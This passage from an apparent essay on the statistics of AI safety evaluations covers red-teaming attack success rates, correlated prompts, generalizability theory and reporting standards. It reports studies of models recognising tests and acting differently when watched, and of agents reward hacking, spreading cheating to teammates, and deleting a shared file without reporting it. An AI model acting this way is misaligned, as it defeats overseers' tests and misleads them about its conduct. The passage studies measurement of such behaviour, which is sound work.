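*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It finds the most extreme tenth of responses, searches near the prompts that produced them for the next most extreme tenth, and so on. Four steps reach an event with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The experiments covered excessively long and repetitive responses, so they don't show how well the method works for dangerous content.

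Both methods estimate a rate for a specified set of prompts, which may not match real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 ordinary user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, but the comparison didn't include any. Without some assumption linking benchmark prompts to real use, a model that produces no harmful responses on a benchmark could still cause harm at any rate in real use.

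An average score also depends on the mix of requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% mainly report the share of tests passed or failed, which many readers take as a probability of harm. They propose multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by how often users make such requests. In their figures, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of benchmark requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Sexual requests were also over a hundred times as common in a public collection of chats, so the expected failures in use differ about 800-fold. Reweighting can't help with a harm that the benchmark leaves out, and 81% of the benchmarks tested only risks their designers defined in advance.

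### Tests that safe and unsafe models fail equally

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to any test procedure, including adaptive red teaming. The two harm rates become q_1, the probability that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q_0, the probability that it appears to elicit harm from a safe one. If n independent repetitions all find no harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q_1)/(1 − q_0)]^n.

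If both probabilities are 90%, the ratio is 1 however often the evaluator repeats the procedure. Whether the attack succeeds or fails, the result is equally likely for both models, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. This could happen if the attack elicits only harmless, widely available information and the judge marks it as dangerous.

| Procedure (invented figures) | Success on unsafe model | Success on safe model | Likelihood ratio of one clean result |
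|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the models well | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Barely separates them | 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| Doesn't separate them | 90% | 90% | 1 |

All three procedures have the same attack success rate (ASR) on the unsafe model. When the harm rate is 0.1%, one clean result from the best procedure gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts. To measure q_1, an evaluator needs a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Developers often build such models, but Kaur says they almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them.

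If a strong adaptive attack eventually breaks every model, its eventual success is little help in comparing them. The time or number of attempts it needed can still be useful, as can its success rate within a fixed budget.

### Related prompts and campaigns

All these calculations count independent trials. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. An independent repetition would start again with a different person or random seed. Counting each prompt as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence from a failed campaign.

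Prompts in a fixed benchmark can also be related, for example when the designers wrote several versions of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The earlier formula for correlated judges applies to each such family of prompts. For 520 prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 520/(1 + 24 × 0.1), or about 153. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result would then shift the odds roughly twofold instead of fourteenfold. Kaur notes that using an effective sample size in the likelihood ratio is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model for a proper analysis.

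Correlations can be far higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark rather than a safety one, has roughly 5,000 questions generated from a much smaller set of rules. Results for questions from the same rule had an average correlation of 0.896, so the full set gave only about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widened a typical 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and the three leading models were no longer distinguishable.

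*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated responses to one prompt. Kaur gives an example from the 2023 report on Claude 2, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted at least one harmful response for four of them. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%. But users receive individual responses, and the failure rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five responses to each of those four prompts were harmful.

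### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently throughout it than it would in deployment, and no choice of prompts can make the trials independent. Suppose a safe model never fails, and an unsafe one has a 20% chance of recognising the benchmark and behaving well throughout. The unsafe model then produces a clean result at least 20% of the time, however long the benchmark is. The likelihood ratio of a clean result for an unsafe model versus a safe one is therefore at least 0.2, so even a million clean responses would raise the odds that the model is safe at most fivefold.

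Current models can often recognise tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test and real conversations. For a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time (counting ties as half). Within each developer's family, the newest model did best. The scores also depended on which model had produced the real conversations, which accounted for 11% of the variation in one crossed experiment.

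A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that recognising a test, changing behaviour because of it and being steerable in this respect were only weakly related. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing models' awareness of being tested made some safer and others less safe. Li and colleagues suggest that a model might behave worse in a test because it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

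A test can still be valid when a model shows signs of recognising it as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some real tasks also look like tests. If a model would be equally suspicious of the same task in deployment, its behaviour in the test is still representative.

OpenAI researchers have tried to remove the clues that a conversation is a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and had a new model write the next reply. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It classified simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

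The simulations also gave useful forecasts of how often models would misbehave after release. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused problems before. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, and the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

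Making simulated conversations realistic doesn't make rare failures easier to observe. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%, but a service that handles a billion conversations would have about a hundred such failures on average.

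## Which conditions must an evaluator sample for which claim?

An evaluator can't choose which conditions to sample until she knows what she wants to claim. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) reads safety evaluations as experiments, asking what a test measured and which claims that supports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting instead from a developer's stated safety claims and designing assessments that could verify or falsify them. Starting from the claim suits generalizability theory, because the claim determines which facets are fixed and which are random.

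| Claim | Object of measurement | Fixed facets | Random facets | Coefficient or bound | What one scaffold and one attack set leave unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This deployed system resists these attacks | Model, scaffold and safeguards together | Scaffold, attacks | Tasks, runs | Absolute standard error of the ASR | Little, if the scaffold is the deployed one |
| This model is safer than that one | Model | None | Tasks, attacks, scaffolds, runs | Eρ² and the standard error of a difference | That the order holds under other attacks and in other scaffolds |
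| This model is robust under any ordinary scaffold | Model | Attacks | Scaffolds, tasks, runs | Lower bound on the share of scaffolds in which it passes | Nearly the whole claim |
| Its failure rate is below a threshold | Model in its deployed scaffold | Scaffold | Tasks, attacks, runs | Upper confidence limit, or Φ adjusted for the threshold | That the rate holds for other attacks and for the mix of requests in real use |
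| No realistic attacker will succeed | Model, scaffold and safeguards together | Scaffold, attackers' budget and access | Attackers, goals | No coefficient, only a bound on the share of attackers who succeed | Every attack that nobody tried |

Judges are a random facet for all five claims, but sampling them doesn't remove an error they share. The claim about a deployed system has a standard error but no coefficient, because both coefficients compare the differences between objects to the error, and this claim covers only one object.

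Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. Taken literally, this narrow claim fixes every facet except runs, so one scaffold and one attack set can support it. Most readers will take it as the broader claim in the table, which would require a study that crosses models with tasks, attacks and scaffolds. Even the narrow claim requires testing both models under equal conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues liken unequal conditions to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

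"Any ordinary scaffold" is a stronger claim than "the average ordinary scaffold", so a small standard error isn't enough. Suppose a share q of ordinary scaffolds would keep the model's ASR below a chosen limit. If the evaluator draws n_s scaffolds at random, the model passes in all of them with probability q^n_s. The smallest share that a clean sweep leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is therefore

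q = 0.05^(1/n_s)

| Scaffolds tested, all passed | Share of ordinary scaffolds that would pass, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A model that passes in one scaffold could still fail in 95% of the others. An evaluator who assumes that scaffold effects are normally distributed can test fewer scaffolds, but the claim then depends on that assumption.

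The same formula applies to attackers if each trial is a whole campaign by an independent team. If three red teams all fail, up to 63% of comparable teams might still succeed. More failed campaigns would lower this upper bound but never bring it to zero, and it doesn't cover teams with more skill or time than those tested.

### The argument over fixed and random facets

Psychologists have argued for fifty years about when an experimenter may treat test materials as fixed. Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised experiments that drew conclusions about language from a small set of words. For example, an experimenter might time people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The usual analysis tested whether a difference in reading times would recur with new people, but not with new words. With enough people, a difference caused by three awkward verbs becomes statistically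 significant, and the experimenter draws a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

Clark's remedy combines two F ratios, which compare an effect with the variation around it. F₁ uses the variation between people and F₂ the variation between words:

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 12 and F₂ is 3, min F′ is 2.4. Increasing F₁ to 120 increases min F′ only to 2.9. As long as F₂ stays at 3, min F′ can never exceed 3. An evaluator who adds tasks but keeps using the same few scaffolds faces a similar limit.

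Wike and Church (1976) replied that such tests wrongly assume experimenters draw their words at random, which they hardly ever do, and that the tests miss real effects. They thought experimenters should establish generality by repeating the experiment with new materials. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) later argued that many experiments don't need min F′, because the experimenter has matched the words between conditions or used the same words in each. In red-teaming, the equivalent of using the same words is running the same attacks on every model. This removes the attack variance σ²_a from a comparison of models but leaves the model-by-attack interaction σ²_ma, which was large in several of the red-team datasets described earlier.

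Yarkoni (2022), in *The Generalizability Crisis*, extended Clark's complaint from words to nearly everything psychologists hold constant, including tasks, experimenters and research sites. One of his examples is verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later. About thirty laboratories repeated the experiment with roughly 2,000 participants, but all of them showed the same video of a robbery, so they produced a precise estimate of the effect for one video. Yarkoni showed that the uncertainty grows quickly once an analyst allows for differences between videos. He recommended that researchers either vary their materials and estimate the variance or draw much narrower conclusions.

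Two of the replies bear on safety testing. Lakens (2020), in a blog post reviewing the paper, objected that many experimenters are testing a prediction derived from a theory, not estimating an average over a population of stimuli. They find out where the theory fails by testing it elsewhere. Bear and Phillips (2022), in *Random Effects Won't Solve the Problem of Generalizability*, accepted that conclusions are often too broad but doubted that adding a random effect to the analysis would justify a general conclusion, because materials often differ systematically rather than at random.

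Lakens's argument works for some claims about robustness but not others. A red team that breaks a defence once has refuted the claim that nobody can break it, so the team doesn't need to sample attacks at random. The argument doesn't help a developer who reports a low attack success rate, because that rate is an average and its meaning depends on what it averages over. To use the argument, the developer would have to state a prediction that could fail, such as "the filter blocks encoded requests in any language", and let hostile testers look for an exception.

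Bear and Phillips's objection is harder to answer. Evaluators do pick attacks systematically, and the variance between four famous jailbreaks may be a poor guide to jailbreaks in general. But treating the four as fixed doesn't make the broad claim more reliable, because it leaves σ²_a and σ²_ma out of the calculation, which amounts to assuming that both are zero. A rough estimate of the error is better, provided the evaluator says which attacks it came from.

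### Sampling without a list

Evaluators have no sampling frame for attacks or scaffolds, meaning no complete list to sample from, as pollsters have in a voter register. Cornfield and Tukey (1956), in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, described inference in this situation as a bridge with two spans. The first span runs from the observed cases to a population of cases like them, and it rests on statistics. The second runs from that population to the one the analyst cares about, and it rests on knowledge of the subject. Evaluators can shorten the second span in several ways, which suit different claims.

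An evaluator can replace a vague universe of attacks with a list, such as "every attack in this public library on 1 December". The list serves as a sampling frame from which anyone can draw at random, but developers can read it too. Chouldechova and colleagues' threat model instead defines the universe by conditions, such as whether the attacker can develop attacks on the target itself or has to transfer them from another model. That definition is closer to the real concern, but it doesn't provide a list to sample from at random.

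For scaffolds, a complete list may be realistic. If eight coding scaffolds account for most use of a model, those eight are the universe. Cornfield and Tukey's formulas for finite universes multiply the error variance from sampling n_s of N scaffolds by 1 − n_s/N. Testing five of the eight therefore leaves 3/8 of the variance that the usual formula gives. Testing all eight leaves none, which is the fixed case. With an unlimited N the factor is 1, which is the random case. Testing only part of a short list falls between these two cases.

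**Stratifying attacks by type** keeps differences between categories out of the error in the overall attack success rate (ASR). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter on red teaming as measurement, recommends that, before attacks begin, evaluators write a test specification listing the attack categories, a minimum number of items for each, a target range of difficulty and the criteria for a failure. If category h has weight w_h, the overall rate is Σ w_h ASR_h, and its error variance is Σ w_h² σ²_h/n_h, where σ²_h is the variance within the category and n_h is the number of items sampled from it.

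How much stratifying helps depends on the categories. In Van Doren and Ford's data, stratifying by attack strategy would remove only about 12% of the variance between prompts. Stratifying by where the attacker places the instructions would be more useful for comparing agents, since the model ranking in Sakib and colleagues' study depended heavily on that placement. Under any scheme, an evaluation can still miss kinds of attack that the taxonomy leaves out.

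The specification also requires a choice between breadth and depth. Stanford AIMS Lab compares 50 red-teamers who each spend an hour across many categories with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single category. Both plans take 50 hours. The broad plan samples ten times as many people and gives a better estimate of the average across categories. The deep plan gives better evidence about determined attackers, at least in the categories it covers.

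A company that will run one model in one scaffold can test the model in that scaffold and limit its claim to it. This option takes the least work and is often the right one. But the claim no longer applies once the company changes the scaffold, and others who repeat the score tend to leave out the qualification.

Most evaluators would probably do best to test only with the scaffold in use, choose attacks by type from a defined list, add a few independent red teams, and limit the published claim to what those tests cover.

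### Facets that tests often leave out

Researchers have mostly studied tasks, attacks, scaffolds and judges, but instructions are also a facet. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, with one run per combination, and audited all 1,518 records. Under the baseline prompt, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, for example by searching the web for a published solution. The rate at which models cheated fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure.

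That drop is a large main effect of the instructions. There was also some sign of an interaction, since cheating increased for four models. With 23 runs per model and prompt, a single run changes a model's rate by 4.3 points, so small increases could be due to chance. The kind of cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. An evaluator who watched only for web searches would have overestimated the benefit of the stricter prompts.

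The presence of other agents may matter even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where the share that cheated again was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone is therefore a poor predictor of how often agents cheat in a team. Agents in one network aren't independent trials, so an evaluator has to run several networks to generalize across them.

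The language of the prompts, the agent's tools and the date of the model version can all change a score too, as earlier examples showed. Two more facets are easy to overlook:

- *Conversation length.* A single message and a long exchange give an attacker different opportunities. Averaging over lengths makes sense only if the evaluator knows how long real conversations are.
- *Safeguards.* A hosted model may have filters around it that a company loses when it runs an open-weight model itself. The model alone and the model with its filters are different objects of measurement.

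The red team is also a facet, and developers have begun to compare red teams directly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company set a goal of having an automated method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all of its bug-bounty participants together. The company marked the goal as completed in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Comparing two red teams on the same safeguards is the right design for this facet, but two teams are too few to estimate a variance.

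No evaluator can sample all of these facets. She can fix most of them at the values expected in use, record those values, and spend her budget on sampling the facet that interacts most with the model in a pilot.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and its public results are good ones to test against the table. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks (reward hacking). For each of 20 models, the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

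| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments, that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, and that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Neither Gray Swan's overview nor Faisal names the scaffold, so it is best treated as fixed but unknown.

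With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs. (Some scenarios must have more variants, or some runs are missing, because 125 equally weighted runs can't produce a rate of 4.1%.) The interval for Opus 5.5 is about as wide as 125 independent runs would give. But runs of the same scenario may well be correlated. In the extreme case, if an agent always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, its rate would be 4%, with a standard error of 4 points as an estimate for scenarios of this kind. The interval from 1.2% to 7.8% would then be far too narrow for a general claim.

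On the same assumption of 125 independent runs, Astra's lead over Fable is about 1.7 standard errors and Fable's lead over Gemini 4 Neon is about 1.3, so neither is clear. The 50-point gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 is much clearer. If Grok cheated in every run of half the scenarios and never in the rest, the choice of 25 scenarios would add a standard error of 10 points. If all the scenarios in an environment behaved alike, leaving only 11 independent ones, it would add 15 points, which is still less than a third of the gap.

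| Claim | Support from the tracker |
|---|---|
| The tested systems cheat at about these rates on these scenarios | Good |
| GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Grok 4.7 | Good, for similar scenarios and the scaffold that Gray Swan used |
| GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Claude Fable 5.2 | Suggestive |
| Claude Opus 5.5 rarely cheats in any ordinary scaffold | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 5.5 cheats in fewer than 10% of runs | Fair, for similar scenarios if their results vary little, but a limit of 5% is inside the interval |
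| Nothing an agent realistically meets will make it cheat | None |

The last row replaces the claim about attackers, because the cheating benchmark has no attacker. Kouremetis's and Vaid's results show why the claim in that row needs separate evidence.

The tracker also doesn't show which model is safer overall. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article on the tracker's launch, gives results for attacks hidden in an agent's inputs. Two Gemini 4 models did best, slightly ahead of Anthropic's models. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 2.3% for one and 2.5% for the other. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL it was 94.3%, which would be about 17% per attack if the attacks were independent. But Gemini 4 models cheated two to five times as often as Fable 5.2.

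Measured cheating rates also depend on how cheating is detected. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and describes the results as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss cases. NIST similarly presents the figures from its review of old agent logs as detections by its current tool, not as absolute rates. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with an earlier NIST finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench. The two figures can't be compared directly because they have different denominators and come from different prompts and models, but the hundredfold gap shows why each needs to be quoted with its conditions.

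*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids part of this problem by planting cheats that a program can detect automatically. Its results cover a narrower range of cheating, because the program may miss cheats that the agent invents.

### What official guidance asks for

US and European guidance both cover more than an average score, but they differ in emphasis. The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is voluntary and mainly concerns capabilities, though NIST considers many of its practices applicable to robustness. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft tells evaluators to define their objective, document the test settings and qualify their claims. The draft identifies two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's responses and the sampling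 of test items, and warns that an analysis may omit variation from prompt format or the task environment. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

Princeton University's researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 frontier models, want the final version to make repetition a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Both positions are defensible because they serve different claims. Extra runs of the same task soon stop helping an evaluator estimate an average, but a claim about consistency requires measuring the variation between runs. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same identifiable tasks every time, which its developer can fix or exclude, or it may fail unpredictably on any task.

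The Princeton researchers also ask evaluators to vary the wording of requests, the format of data and the reliability of the infrastructure, and to report how much performance changes. Their list omits scaffolds and attackers, so an evaluator who followed it would still have no estimate of σ²_ms or σ²_ma.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary too, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity (results that are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. They also commit to matching the abilities of realistic misusers and the expected context of use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. In generalizability theory's terms, the code fixes the scaffold at the deployed one and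 defines the universe of attackers by ability. This design suits claims about a deployed system better than claims about a model in general. The code doesn't specify how many scaffolds, attackers or runs an evaluation needs.

Signatories report to the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each evaluation, how results compare across versions and settings, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office can request more. Five samples show a reader what the test looked like but are too few to estimate variance. If 4% of responses are failures, five samples have only an 18% chance of including one. Neither document, as described here, requires a crossed design or the publication of every trial.

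### A minimum reporting list

Other researchers can estimate variance components only if the evaluator publishes a result for every trial. An average for each model hides all the interactions, and an average for each model and task still mixes the interaction between them with chance. The essential item is a file with one row per trial, including failed and excluded ones, and these columns:

- the model, its exact version and the date, with any reasoning setting and temperature
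- the scaffold and its version, the tools, the standing instructions and any safeguards
- an identifier for the task, and for the benchmark or environment it belongs to
- the attack method and its settings, an identifier for the person or model that made the attempt, and whether that attacker had developed the attack on this model or another
- the language, the number of the attempt and the number of turns in the conversation
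- an identifier for the run, so that repeated trials of one combination are recognisable
- the verdict of each judge, with the judge's version and instructions, and a human verdict where one exists
- for an excluded trial, the reason

The evaluator should include with the file a short statement of which claim the test supports, which facets are fixed, how the conditions of the random facets were chosen, how many attempts counted as one trial, and what error rates the judge had on each model's responses.

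Gray Swan keeps its test items secret so that developers can't train on them, but the analysis is still possible because it requires only a consistent identifier for each item, not the text. According to Faisal, the company already publishes data for each model and environment. That is enough to estimate how differently the models behave from one environment to another, but not to separate variation between scenarios from variation between reruns. A full file with one row per run would have about 2,500 rows for 20 models, 25 scenarios and five repetitions.

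Trial-level results also let readers produce summaries that the evaluator didn't report. If the evaluator repeated each prompt often enough, a reader worried about persistent attackers can calculate the ASR for ten tries from data collected for one-try scores. With transcripts, another team could also judge the same responses again. Efroni has released all the environments and agent records from the planted-cheat benchmark. If a transcript contains instructions for causing serious harm, the evaluator can withhold the text and still publish the trial's row of data.
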